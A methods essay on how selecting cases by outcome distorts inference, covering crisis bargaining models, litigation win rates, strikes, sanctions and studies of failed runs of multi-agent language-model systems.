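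In the quiet cases, attackers attacked half the time, so on average an attack was worth the same to them as the status quo. But many combinations of payoffs are consistent with this. The table lists four, with the status quo worth 0, and shows how often an attacker with each combination would attack a more resolved defender that resists 84% of the time.

| Attacker's payoff from capitulation | Attacker's payoff from war | Attacks if the defender resists 50% of the time | Attacks if it resists 84% of the time |
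|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 50% | 45% |
| 1 | −1 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | −3 | 50% | 2% |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 63% |

The attacker in the last row is aggressive, and would even be disappointed if the defender gave in. This preference is odd, but the 100 disputes can't rule it out. To tell the four apart, the researcher needs disputes in which the chance of resistance varies for reasons that don't affect the attacker's payoffs. A change of government in the defending state might qualify, if it doesn't also change what the attacker would lose in a war.

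Even then, the researcher learns only how large the payoffs are compared with the errors. The strategic probit fixes the standard deviation of the errors at 1 because doubling every payoff and every error would leave both sides' choices unchanged. So if the errors represent private information, the model can't measure how much of it there was in absolute terms.

### When nobody recorded the earlier choices

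Sometimes the researcher knows only whether there was a war. Nieman (2015), in *Statistical Analysis of Strategic Interaction with Unobserved Player Actions*, gives the example of civil wars. There is plenty of data on their onset, but much less on the earlier decisions by opposition groups to rebel and by governments to repress them. His strategic probit with partial observability estimates the probabilities of these unobserved choices.

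In the two-move game, the same idea means treating quiet cases and capitulations as a single outcome. In the earlier example, the chance of war is 21% both when the defender's net value for resisting is 1 and when it is about −0.45. The researcher can tell these two cases apart by using a factor that affects only the attacker. If the status quo becomes 0.5 worse for the attacker, the chance of war rises to 36% when the defender is resolved but only to 26% when it is not. The resolved defender had been deterring many attackers who now attack, and it fights nearly all of them.

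Nieman reports that his estimator has advantages over ordinary models of yes-or-no outcomes, both in simulations and in an application to civil war, and over split-population models, which allow for some cases having had no chance of war. But the information about the missing choices comes from assumptions about the game and about which factors affect which side. The method still needs cases without a war, so it doesn't work on an archive that contains only breakdowns.

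### Threats that change beliefs

Unlike the defender in the two-move game, the target of a threat in a crisis must guess what its opponent will do next, and the threat itself is part of the evidence. *Revealing Preferences* (Lewis and Schultz, 2003) derives an estimator from a game that models such a crisis. The challenger makes a threat or accepts the status quo, the target concedes or resists, and a challenger that meets resistance fights or backs down. The challenger privately knows its own values for war and for backing down, and the target privately knows its own value for war.

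Let *c* be the chance of a threat, *r* the chance that the target resists it, and *f* the chance that the challenger fights if the target resists.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Status quo | 1 − *c* |
| Target concedes | *c*(1 − *r*) |
| Challenger backs down | *cr*(1 − *f*) |
| War | *crf* |

For each set of payoffs it tries, the computer has to find values of *c*, *r* and *f* that are consistent with one another. It can't work backwards from the last move, as it can for the strategic probit, because *f* depends on which challengers made threats. Their choices depend on how much resistance they expected, which depends on the target's guess about *f*.

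For a group of similar disputes, the records supply only these three numbers, but the parties' choices depend on seven average payoffs. The challenger has four, from the status quo, a concession, backing down and war, and the target has three, from conceding, keeping what it has and war. The researcher therefore has to fix some payoffs in advance and assume that certain factors affect only some of the payoffs.

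A simpler game with the same moves shows what can and can't be separated. *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?* (Schultz 1999) gives the disputed good a value of 1. A challenger that backs down pays an audience cost, and each side privately knows its own cost of war. Suppose the audience cost is 1, challengers' costs of war are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and targets' costs from 0 to 1. In equilibrium, 75% of potential challengers make a threat, targets resist half of the threats, and two thirds of the challengers that meet resistance fight.

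The audience cost can be inferred from how often targets resist. Some potential challengers bluff and others stay out, so bluffing must break even on average. If targets resist half the time, a bluffer is equally likely to gain 1 or incur the audience cost, so that cost must also be 1.

The amount of private information leaves no such trace. The solution is the same whether challengers' costs of war run from 0 to 2, from 0.5 to 1.5, or from 0.9 to 1.1. The average cost is 1 each time, but the target's uncertainty spans a range only a tenth as wide in the last case as in the first. The target cares about the share of challengers who would rather fight than incur the audience cost, which is half in all three cases. A researcher could tell the cases apart by raising the audience cost from 1 to 1.1, since the share willing to fight would rise to 55% with the widest range and 100% with the narrowest.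 But nobody knows audience costs that precisely in real crises.

Researchers also can't use the game to detect aggression, because Schultz assumes for simplicity that war is never better than the status quo for either side. He says this assumption has no significant effect on his results. That may be true for his purposes, but a researcher who fitted this version to real crises would have ruled out one of the three explanations of a breakdown before looking at any data.

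### What happens if the model leaves out signalling

Lewis and Schultz compare their estimator with one based on a version of the game in which both sides have the same information. In that version, challengers don't know their own final payoffs when they make a threat, so the threat can't reveal them. Wand's *Comparing Models of Strategic Choice* (2006) examines the roles of uncertainty and signalling in such comparisons.

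In the example above, half of all potential challengers would fight if resisted, but two thirds of those that make threats would, because some of those that wouldn't fight never make a threat. A researcher using the model without signalling would see two thirds of resisted challengers fight and take this as the rate for all potential challengers. The targets' behaviour wouldn't expose the mistake, because targets that expect two thirds of challengers to fight resist half the time in either model. If the audience cost were 1.5, every potential challenger would make a threat, so targets would learn nothing from a threat and the two models would give the same estimate.

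Choices are only indirect evidence of beliefs. In a laboratory, researchers can ask about beliefs directly and change the payoffs, which historians can't do with governments. Tingley and Wang (2010), in *Belief Updating in Sequential Games of Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, had people play a crisis bargaining game and state what they believed about their opponent's private value. They paid for these answers with a quadratic scoring rule, under which the penalty grows with the square of the error, so players did best by honestly reporting their average expectation. They also changed one payoff between treatments to see whether choices and beliefs moved as the theory predicts.

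The researcher also has to choose which game to use. Fey and Ramsay (2011) point out that theorists have modelled crises as wars of attrition, as exchanges of offers and as short games with a few discrete choices. Even within the same ultimatum game, some theorists assume uncertainty about the costs of war and others about who would win. A threat that reveals an opponent's low costs doesn't change the target's own value for war, but one that reveals a stronger army should lower the target's estimate of its chances. Two researchers could therefore estimate different payoffs from the same records.

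### When the same payoffs allow several patterns

Jo found in 2011 that Lewis and Schultz's model has more than one equilibrium, so the payoffs don't determine what the parties will do.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Half of potential challengers are fighters, who lose 1 in a war and would lose 2 by backing down. The other half are protesters, who would never fight but gain 0.1 at home from making a threat, even if they then back down. Either kind gains 1 if the target concedes. The target gets 0 if it concedes, 1 if the challenger backs down and −2 in a war. Each column of the table is an equilibrium.

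| | Target never resists | Target resists half the time | Target always resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential challengers that make a threat | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Resisted challengers that fight | None are resisted | 33% | 0% |
| Potential disputes that end in war | 0% | 12.5% | 0% |

If targets never resist, both fighters and protesters make threats, so resisting would be too dangerous. If targets always resist, only protesters make threats, so resisting is safe. The parties' resolve and the target's uncertainty about it are the same in both cases, and only their expectations of each other differ.

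This is a problem for estimation because a set of payoffs no longer has a single likelihood. As the computer searches for the payoffs that best fit the data, it may switch from one equilibrium to another, which makes the likelihood jump. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2021) show in *Estimating Signaling Games in International Relations* that this can happen even if the game that produced the data has only one equilibrium, because the search passes through payoffs that allow several. In their simulations, the usual techniques frequently failed to recover the true payoffs, and larger samples didn't help.

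They propose three estimators. The first estimates directly from the records how often targets resist and how often resisted challengers fight. It then assumes the parties expected these rates and estimates the payoffs that would make their choices sensible. In the example, a researcher who saw targets resist half of all threats would use that figure and not need to solve for the other two equilibria. The second estimator repeats these steps, using the new payoffs to improve the estimated rates. The third searches for payoffs and rates together, requiring them to be consistent with an equilibrium.

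All three outperformed the usual techniques in the simulations. When Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco applied them to economic sanctions, they found a U-shaped relationship between audience costs and threats that the usual techniques missed. Leaders with moderate audience costs were the least likely to threaten sanctions. But the two-step approach assumes that disputes that look alike in the data follow the same equilibrium. If some targets in the example always resisted and others never did, the average rate of resistance would not describe any of them.

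### Audience costs as a test case

*Looking for Audience Costs*, a 2001 article by Schultz, argues that the penalties leaders actually suffer for backing down understate audience costs, because leaders who would be punished heavily avoid backing down. The table shows this in his 1999 game, with the same ranges for the costs of war as before. In the last column, every challenger's cost of war is 0.5 higher.

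| | Audience cost 1 | Audience cost 1.5 | Audience cost 1.8 | Audience cost 1.5, costlier war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential challengers that make a threat | 75% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Threats that targets resist | 50% | 33% | 11% | 40% |
| Potential disputes in which the challenger backs down | 12.5% | 8% | 1% | 8% |
| Potential disputes that end in war | 25% | 25% | 10% | 20% |

Suppose half of all states have an audience cost of 1 and half have one of 1.8, so the true average is 1.4. More than 90% of the leaders who back down come from the first group, so their average penalty is only about 1.07. If the audience cost were 2, every challenger would be willing to fight, every target would concede, and nobody would ever see a leader punished.

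One response is to infer the audience cost from how leaders and their opponents behave. The frequency of war is a poor guide, because the table shows that it is 25% whether the audience cost is 1 or 1.5. Schultz makes this point about democracies. On one view, elections make war politically damaging for leaders, so democratic leaders should value it less. On another, elections help leaders reveal their resolve, for instance by raising audience costs. Starting from an audience cost of 1.5, either change can make war rarer. But resistance to threats rises from 33% to 40% if leaders value war less, because more threats are bluffs, and falls to 11% if the audience cost rises to 1.8.

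He therefore examined how targets reacted, using 1,654 militarised disputes from 1816 to 1980. Outside the world wars, targets were less likely to respond militarily if the initiator was a democracy. In a typical dispute over policy between two neighbouring minor powers, the estimated chance of a military response fell from 43% to 34%. When he included disputes from the world wars, the effect was about half as large and no longer statistically significant.

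Even if democratic threats are more credible, audience costs might not be the reason that resistance to them is low. Targets could learn a democracy's intentions from its newspapers or opposition parties before it makes any threat, and Schultz shows that this would also reduce resistance.

Selection could also explain his result. Democratic leaders may look for targets that are likely to give in, perhaps to win easy victories for voters at home. He checked for this by comparing disputes involving the same target country, which removes the effect of any lasting trait that makes a country prone to back down. The logit coefficient on a democratic initiator shrank from −0.40 to −0.28. He couldn't reject the hypothesis that the two coefficients were equal, and tentatively concluded that this kind of selection didn't explain his result.

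That conclusion seems a little generous. The original coefficient had a standard error of 0.16, and if the new one was no more precise, it would not be significant at the 5% level. The check also can't detect a democracy that picks the right moment, for instance when a normally stubborn government is distracted. Schultz acknowledges that traits that change over time or belong to a particular pair of states could still bias the estimate.

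In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), Downes and Sechser argued that the standard datasets contain few real coercive threats and don't properly measure whether threats worked. Schultz's description of his own data partly supports this. The initiator made no demand to change the status quo in about 27% of cases, and a target that took no military action might have conceded or might just have ignored the initiator. He found that dropping the cases without a demand didn't affect his results, but doing so doesn't show whether targets in the remaining cases conceded. Using a dataset built to study coercive threats, Downes and Sechser found that threats from democracies were no more successful than those from other states.

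Their finding undermines the evidence that democratic threats work better, but it doesn't show that democracies have no special audience costs. In Schultz's game, suppose that the audience cost is 1.5 for autocracies and 2 for democracies, but that war costs every democratic challenger an extra 1. Targets then resist exactly a third of threats from each, because the higher audience cost and the costlier war cancel out. But every potential autocratic challenger makes a threat and only two thirds of democratic ones do, a difference that wouldn't show up in a dataset containing only cases where a threat was made.

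## Do lawsuits, strikes and sanctions show the same distortion?

Disputes that end peacefully leave better records in some fields than in military crises. Some courts require lawyers to report settlements, unions and firms sign contracts whether or not there was a strike, and the United States formally announces many of its threats of economic sanctions. Researchers can therefore sometimes compare breakdowns with disputes that settled. Selection affects the results in all three fields, but not always in the same direction.

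### Why close cases go to trial

*The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) gives the best-known account of selection in lawsuits. Its model places each dispute on a line according to how the defendant's conduct compares with the legal standard. In a negligence case, for example, a more careless defendant lies further to the right. The plaintiff wins every case at or to the right of the standard and loses the rest. Both sides know the standard, but each estimates the case's position with a normally distributed error and uses that estimate to work out the plaintiff's chance of winning.

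Let *P* and *D* be the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of that chance, *J* the damages, and *C* the extra cost to both sides together of a trial over a settlement. The plaintiff will accept any sum above *PJ* minus its own extra costs, and the defendant will pay any sum below *DJ* plus its own. No sum satisfies both if

*P* − *D* > *C*/*J*.

Suppose the damages are $100,000 and a trial costs each side $10,000 more than settling. The case then goes to trial if the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning exceeds the defendant's estimate by more than 20 percentage points. In both cases in the table, the plaintiff places the case one standard deviation further right than the defendant does.

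| | Plaintiff's estimate | Defendant's estimate | Least the plaintiff accepts | Most the defendant pays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close case | 50% | 16% | $40,000 | $26,000 | Trial |
| Clear case | 99.9% | 97.7% | $89,900 | $107,700 | Settlement |

The two sides disagree equally about the facts in every case, but the disagreement matters much more in cases near the standard, where it could change who wins.

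### Why plaintiffs might win half of all trials

The next table shows the model's solutions for the same costs. Disputes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If every dispute went to trial, plaintiffs would win 16% of them under one law and 84% under the other.

| Standard deviation of each side's error | Disputes that go to trial | Win rate at trial under the first law | Win rate at trial under the second law |
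|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 21% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 30% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 45% | 55% |

As the parties' estimates improve, only the disputes closest to the legal standard go to trial, and about half of these fall on each side of it. The win rate therefore approaches 50% wherever that standard is set. Priest and Klein inferred that win rates at trial are not evidence of what the law is or how strong the cases are.

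Priest and Klein gave only informal and graphical arguments for the 50% limit, which Lee and Klerman first proved in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses* (2016). The proof requires the two sides to have equal stakes. A doctor accused of malpractice may lose patients as well as damages, so she has more reason to settle the cases she expects to lose, and plaintiffs should win fewer than half of the cases that go to trial. The model also assumes that the parties settle whenever there is a deal they both prefer to a trial, but they may fail to settle if each holds out for a better deal.

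The limit can't be observed, because parties who predicted verdicts perfectly would never go to trial. Priest and Klein thought American courts were close to it, since only about 1% of cases reached trial and they assumed that the rest settled. But judges decide many cases on motions before trial. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, Klerman and Lee's review of the model, puts the American settlement rate at around two thirds and notes that it is often 20% or lower elsewhere. There is no particular reason to expect a 50% win rate in courts that far from the limit.

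If selection is only partial, trials still carry information. In the table, changing the law moves the win rate from 21% to 79% when the parties' errors are large, and from 45% to 55% when they are small. Klerman and Lee (2014) find in *Inferences from Litigated Cases* that, under a wide range of plausible assumptions, a large enough change in the plaintiff's favour raises the win rate enough to detect in samples of reasonable size. A change in damages is harder to interpret because it can move the win rate either way.

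### When one side knows more

In Priest and Klein's model, the two parties are equally well informed. Suppose instead that plaintiffs would win 80% of one half of disputes and 20% of the other half, and only the defendant knows which kind it faces. The plaintiff makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. With the same damages and costs as before, a defendant with an 80% chance of losing will pay up to $90,000, and one with a 20% chance will pay up to $30,000. A demand of $30,000 is always accepted. A demand of $90,000 is accepted half the time and otherwise leads to a trial worth $10,000 to the plaintiff on average, so it yields an average of $50,000 overall. The plaintiff therefore demands $90,000, only the weaker claims go to trial, and plaintiffs win 20% of trials.

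If the plaintiff instead has the information and the defendant makes the offer, the defendant does best by offering $10,000. Only plaintiffs with weak claims accept, so plaintiffs win 80% of trials. The disputes, the law and the costs are the same in both versions, and plaintiffs would win half the time if every dispute went to trial.

*Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible* (Shavell 1996) shows that, in a model with private information, plaintiffs can win any share of the cases that go to trial, whatever share of the settled cases they would have won. Gelbach (2016) finds the same under the settlement rule that Priest and Klein used. A low win rate at trial is therefore poor evidence that most claims are weak. Klerman and Lee's conclusion still holds because it concerns changes in the win rate, but a researcher who relies on it must assume that the mix of disputes didn't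 change for some other reason at the same time.

### What happens when researchers can see the settlements

The most direct test of selection that Klerman and Lee describe is Studdert and Mello's study of medical malpractice. Experts reviewed the files of settled and tried claims and judged whether each involved a medical error. Only 10% of the claims that involved an error went to trial, compared with 23% of those that didn't. If half of all claims involved an error, only about 30% of tried claims would. A researcher who read only trial records would think malpractice claims were much weaker than they are.

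This result could arise because doctors know more than patients about what went wrong, or because doctors have more to lose. The claims show that the parties selected themselves but not why they did, as with the crises in Huth and Russett's data.

Tests of the 50% prediction are less clear. Most studies find that plaintiffs' win rate at trial differs from 50%, but few have information about settled cases or the parties' stakes. *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory* (Waldfogel 1993) compared different kinds of case instead. According to Klerman and Lee, the win rate was very close to 50% where only about 10% of cases went to trial, and often far from 50% where trials were common. *Toward a taxonomy of disputes* (Siegelman and Waldfogel 1999) later estimated trial and win rates together and found that the model fitted four of six case types.

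Siegelman and Donohue tested whether win rates reflect the quality of cases. They expected people who lost their jobs in a recession to bring weaker discrimination claims, because difficulty finding new work would give them more reason to sue. The win rate at trial did fall in recessions, though it should have stayed the same if selection were as strong as Priest and Klein thought.

Selection can also begin before anyone files a suit. *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis* (1997) assumes that individuals vary more than corporations in how burdensome they find litigation. Someone who doesn't mind going to court will sue over a weak claim and is also less likely to settle. In data on more than 200,000 federal civil suits, individual plaintiffs did go to trial more often than corporate ones, and they won less often. Comparing tried cases with settled ones wouldn't correct for this, because both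 groups contain only plaintiffs who chose to sue.

Contingent-fee cases in New York City show little sign of selection. New York requires lawyers who work for a share of the winnings to file statements that disclose settlement amounts. *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (Helland, Klerman and colleagues, 2017) used these statements for 2004 to 2013 and found that 84% of cases settled, with almost exactly the same average recovery as in litigated cases. Klerman and Lee call a related finding from the same kind of data unusual. Similar average recoveries also don't show that the claims were equally strong, because a strong claim for a small sum can be worth as much as a weak claim for a large one. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that selection must have distorted a particular finding.

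### Strikes as a way of proving low profits

A firm that says it can't afford a higher wage may be telling the truth, but a profitable firm would say the same. A strike can help tell them apart, because a profitable firm loses more from each day without production. Cramton and Tracy's *Unions, Bargaining and Strikes* treats labour disputes as a signal of how much the firm is willing to pay. Firms willing to pay a lot agree to high wages quickly, while firms willing to pay less endure a dispute to get lower wages.

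Suppose a contract covers the next 100 working days. A worker's output is worth either $200 or $120 a day to the firm, and only the firm knows which. The union demands $118 a day. If the firm refuses, the union strikes for 20 days and then settles for $100 a day. The table shows the firm's profit per worker over the 100 days.

| Value of a worker's daily output | Profit if the firm pays $118 at once | Profit if it takes the strike and then pays $100 |
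|---|---|---|
| $200 | $8,200 | $8,000 |
| $120 | $200 | $1,600 |

The more profitable firm pays $118, and the less profitable one refuses and faces a strike. The union could avoid all strikes by asking for $100, but if it cares only about total wages, it does better by demanding $118 as long as the chance that the firm is the more profitable one is above about 53%. It also can't call off the strike when a firm refuses, because the more profitable firm would then refuse too.

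In this example, wages are $18 a day lower after strikes than in contracts signed without one. The firms that took strikes would never have paid $118, and those that paid it did so only because they expected a strike otherwise. A researcher therefore can't infer from the wage gap that striking harms workers, because the low wage after a strike is evidence about the firm's profits, not about what the workers would have earned if they had been unable to strike.

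Strike records also leave out some disputes. Cramton and Tracy point out that in many countries a union can keep negotiating after a contract expires, with the old terms still in force until it calls a strike. A firm can therefore hold out for a lower wage for months without appearing in strike records.

Card (1990), in *Strikes and Wages*, tested a model whose basic premise is that wages vary with strike outcomes, using data on negotiated wages, regional unemployment, and each industry's prices and output. Wages were lower where unemployment was higher, and higher where the industry's selling prices were higher. Strikes were less likely when unemployment rose and more likely when selling prices rose. But Card found no systematic relation between wages and strike outcomes.

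Fisher (1991), in *An Empirical Study of the Adverse Selection Model of Strikes*, objected that earlier studies had used figures for industries instead of individual firms. This could hide the effect of private information, since the theory concerns what a firm knows about itself and the union doesn't. Fisher matched 2,459 Canadian contracts from 1964 to 1985 with data on the firms that signed them, and the results supported the theory's main predictions. But the model estimates whether a strike occurs, so the results make private information a more plausible cause of strikes without overturning Card's result about wages.

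Differences in labor law can also hide a link between strikes and lower wages. In *The Effect of Collective Bargaining Legislation on Strikes and Wages*, Tracy and Cramton find that banning firms from hiring replacement workers is associated with higher wages and with more frequent and longer strikes, which they consider consistent with private-information theories of bargaining. Under any one law, firms that take strikes may pay less than firms that don't, but places with the ban would have both more strikes and higher wages. If a researcher pooled data from both kinds of places without accounting for the ban, the two patterns could cancel out.

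### Sanctions that never had to begin

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, aid or finance that a government, the sender, uses to change another government's policy. They have a poor reputation, and in a standard dataset of 116 cases they succeeded only 34% of the time. But the sender threatened sanctions without imposing them in only five of those cases. A target that would give in to sanctions does better to give in before they start, if it believes the threat, so the dataset probably omits many of the successes.

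In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, Drezner (2003) looked for these cases in American disputes over trade barriers, labour standards and environmental protection, where official procedures make threats explicit. He counted a case as a success only if the target made significant concessions and carried them out.

| Subject of the dispute | Success when the US only threatened | Success when it imposed sanctions | Success in all cases |
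|---|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 40 of 71 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) | 52% |
| Labour standards | 15 of 26 (58%) | 0 of 7 (0%) | 45% |
| Environment | 35 of 38 (92%) | 20 of 38 (53%) | 72% |
| Total | 90 of 135 (67%) | 25 of 60 (42%) | 59% |

A researcher who looked only at imposed sanctions would have put the success rate at 42% instead of 59%. The difference for trade barriers alone is not quite significant at the 10% level, but the other two differences are significant at the 1% level. Many of the successes among imposed environmental sanctions also fit the argument, since the target often gave in within days, once it realised the threat was not a bluff.

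Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, used a much broader dataset of threats from 1945 to 2005. Of 625 threats, 134 (21%) succeeded before the sender imposed sanctions. Senders went on to impose sanctions in 285 cases, and 93 of those (33%) succeeded. The 21% is a share of all threats, while Drezner's 67% is a share of the disputes that ended without sanctions. The comparable figure in Morgan and Kobayashi's data is 39% of 340 disputes, so threats succeeded more often than imposed sanctions, as in Drezner's data. The overall success rate was 36%, and counting only imposed sanctions understates it by about 4 percentage points, compared with 17 in Drezner's data. His cases may have been unusually favourable to threats, because they all involved a powerful sender with a formal procedure for carrying out its threats.

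Morgan and Kobayashi also doubt that bargaining explains the pattern. In the model they tested, threats should work better when the issue matters more to the sender, but in their data these threats worked less well. They conclude that senders and targets seem to pay very little attention to each other. Their measure may partly explain the result. They treated an issue as important to the sender if it concerned military action, territory or weapons supplies, but they also listed these as important to the target, so targets may have resisted because they cared about the issue too.

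Nooruddin (2002) used a selection model to estimate the imposition and success of sanctions together, and found that the unmeasured factors that make imposition more likely make success less likely, which is consistent with Drezner's counts. Drezner objects that the model has no threat stage and that its measure of success partly reflects how long the sanctions lasted, so a few very long embargoes, such as the one against Cuba, could account for the result.

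Counting threats doesn't remove all selection. Drezner notes that a government may consider sanctions but never threaten them because it expects them to fail. Leaving out those cases would make threats look more effective than sanctions would be if governments used them more widely. Other governments may avoid offending the sender because they expect sanctions, and his data don't include those successes either.

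### Why the direction differs

The better-informed party tends to settle early if it would do badly in open conflict, whether it is a careless doctor, a profitable firm or a vulnerable target of sanctions. The direction of the bias depends on which party is better informed and on what the researcher measures. Studies of sanctions measure concessions by the target, but cases where the target concedes before sanctions are imposed are left out of the data, so sanctions look less effective than they are. In lawsuits, the plaintiffs' win rate at trial understates their rate for all disputes if defendants are better informed and overstates it if plaintiffs are. If both sides are equally well informed and have equal stakes, the trial win rate tends towards 50%, which may be above or below the rate for all disputes.

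Wages are lower after strikes than in other contracts if the union is mainly uncertain about the firm's profits. But a union may also have private information, for instance about how long its members can go without pay. A union with large savings would then hold out for more while others settled early, and wages would be higher after strikes. If both kinds of uncertainty were present in Card's data, their effects could have cancelled out, so that he found no relation between strikes and wages even if private information had caused every strike.

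## What goes wrong when an AI evaluation studies only failed episodes?

Historians often lack records of disputes that never broke out, but evaluators of AI agents can log every episode (one complete run of an interaction between agents), whatever its outcome. Many still concentrate on the failures because they want to fix them. The failures in the best-known studies are mostly wrong answers and unfinished tasks, not bargaining breakdowns, but selecting episodes by outcome causes the same problems in both cases.

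### How three studies chose their runs

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). It covers systems in which several language models share a task, such as ChatDev, whose agents play roles in a software company. Annotators read more than 150 traces (full logs of runs) from five systems and sorted the faults they found into 14 types, such as repeating a step or ignoring another agent's input.

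The MAST sample was selected by system and task, not by whether runs failed, so it includes successful runs. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, reused 1,048 MAST traces with outcomes they could verify, and their counts imply that 183 of these runs succeeded. But the main MAST results combine successes and failures. An early version of the MAST paper attributes 42% of faults to specification, 37% to coordination between agents and 21% to checking the results. These are shares of all faults, so they don't show whether a run with a particular fault is more likely to fail. The description of the published dataset, *MAD*, lists the system, model, task, trace and 14 yes-or-no labels for each of 1,642 runs, but no outcome.

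*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies debates in which several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. The researchers based their taxonomy of failures on the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round, but they also labelled 500 successful debates for comparison.

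The selection rule left out 332 failures that ended after a single round, usually because all the agents had independently given the same wrong answer. Excluding them produces part of the conclusion that failures come mainly from poor recovery and group decisions, not from isolated first-round mistakes. But the effect is small. Recovery problems appeared in 95% of the failures studied, and the figure would still be 86% if the omitted failures were included and none of them had such problems.

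Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, studied single agents that use tools to do jobs such as changing flight bookings. They drew 50 tasks at random from each of five benchmarks, using 30 of each 50 for analysis and holding back the other 20 for testing. They classified 142 failed traces by the first step that went wrong. They also used the successful runs to calculate how often each step failed when it appeared and to test their fixes. So none of the three studies discarded successes altogether, and some of their claims rest on better evidence than a list of failures.

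### What a catalogue of faults is good for

A developer can often fix a fault without knowing how common it is in successful runs. Song and colleagues found that agents working with medical records often missed part of a patient's history because the tool returned only some of the records by default. After they changed the tool to also report how many records there were, failures of this kind fell from 10 to 0 across 30 medical tasks with GPT-4.1.

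They then measured success over all tasks, including those that had succeeded before. Success rates rose by an average of 11.8% on the tasks used to design the fixes and 7.0% on the tasks held back. Their claim that a better environment makes agents more reliable depends on this comparison, and the 142 failures alone could not have established it.

Cemri and colleagues claim that many failures come from the design of the system and not just the limits of the models. Their best evidence is also an intervention. Two sets of changes to ChatDev improved its results by 9.4% and 15.6%, which shows that design matters in that system. The fault counts are weaker evidence, because a more capable model might avoid a fault that annotators had classified as a design problem. Cemri and colleagues also conjecture that better models alone won't eliminate the faults.

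A cause's share of failures can mislead even when the purpose is debugging. After the change to the medical tool, GPT-4.1's medical failures fell from 11 to 5, but the share caused by running out of its token or turn budget rose from 0% to 80%. Some agents that would have stopped early now read enough records to use up their budget. Song and colleagues note that fixing one fault can reveal another.

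Finding the same categories again shows that the catalogue is stable, but not that the categories cause failure. Among the MAST annotators, Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, rose from 0.24 to 0.88 after they refined the definitions, where 1 is perfect agreement. When Pitre and colleagues asked people to describe failed debates without seeing the taxonomy, 93% of the errors these people noticed fitted one of its detailed labels. Annotators might agree equally well on whether an agent said "please", but that would not be evidence that politeness made the run fail.

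A stable catalogue may also not suit every kind of agent. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST came from systems whose agents shared a workspace and an orchestrator, the agent that directs the others. Some of the faults MAST lists change meaning when the agents work for different people. Withholding information is one of them, since a negotiating agent that keeps its client's reservation value secret may be doing its job.

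### The missing comparison

In a hypothetical evaluation of 10,000 bargaining episodes, 400 end in breakdown, and an agent made a threat in 240 of those. The evaluator reports that "60% of failures involve threats". To judge whether threats make breakdown more likely, the evaluator also needs to know how often agents made threats in the 9,600 successes.

| Successful episodes with a threat | Breakdown rate with a threat | Breakdown rate without one |
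|---|---|---|
| 4,800 (50%) | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| 5,760 (60%) | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 7,200 (75%) | 3.2% | 6.3% |

All three rows contain the same 400 failures. If the first row is correct, breakdown is about one and a half times as likely after a threat, but more than 95% of episodes with threats still succeed. In the other two rows, threats make no difference or go with fewer breakdowns.

Even the right comparison, between episodes with and without threats, doesn't show that threats cause breakdowns. Suppose that 2,500 of the episodes are hard, because the parties' limits are close together, and the other 7,500 are easy. Hard episodes break down 10% of the time and easy ones 2% of the time, whether or not anyone makes a threat. If agents make threats in 1,740 hard episodes and 3,300 easy ones, the breakdown rates are again 4.8% with a threat and 3.2% without, even though forbidding threats wouldn't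 prevent any breakdowns.

Huang and colleagues give a real example of the first problem. They looked for local errors that did not decide a run's outcome on their own, and found at least one in 75% of failed runs and 54% of successful runs. Based on their counts, 89% of runs with such an error failed, compared with 77% of runs without one. Some of this gap may come from pooling different systems, since all 223 runs of one system, HyperAgent, failed, and those runs contained about a quarter of the errors.

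Pitre and colleagues' comparison changes which errors seem important. The table shows how often each type of error appeared in debates from the six non-coding datasets.

| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Using tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Recovering from mistakes | 37% | 94% |
| Reaching a group decision | 51% | 93% |
| Premature consensus, one kind of group-decision error | 20% | 71% |

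Misuse of evidence affected more than a third of the failed debates, but it was just as common in the successful ones. Someone who saw only the failures might blame it for the outcome. The researchers conclude that failed and successful debates differ mainly in whether the agents recover from their mistakes.

That conclusion is less secure than the table suggests, because the researchers labelled the two groups differently. The prompt for failed debates was worded as if something had gone wrong, while the prompt for successful ones did not reveal the outcome. The researchers acknowledge the problem and interpret only large gaps. But they also report a separate set of 152 pairs of debates, which a model labelled without access to the outcomes. Each pair had one right and one wrong answer to the same question. Premature consensus appeared in 134 of these 304 debates, split almost evenly between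 right and wrong answers.

The gap between 71% and 20% had nearly vanished. The reason is unclear because the paired debates also used a different labelling model, stricter definitions and a preference for debates of at least three rounds. But some of the original gap probably came from the labels. The taxonomy's definition of failed recovery after disagreement refers to the correct final answer, so a debate that ends with the wrong answer meets it more easily.

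The same concern applies to *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which used MAST labels to compare failed and successful runs of three models. The largest difference was in incorrect verification, which appeared in 66% of failures and 14% of successes for Gemini-3-Flash. The label means an agent approved a wrong output, and a run that ends correctly has fewer wrong outputs to approve.

Studying only failures can also make a helpful change look harmful. In Pitre and colleagues' experiments on two sets of questions, letting agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Consensus errors made up a larger share of the failures in systems with tools, even though retrieval made these errors rarer overall. For example, if consensus errors hypothetically rose from 80% to 90% of failures, they would still fall from about 60% to 33% of all debates.

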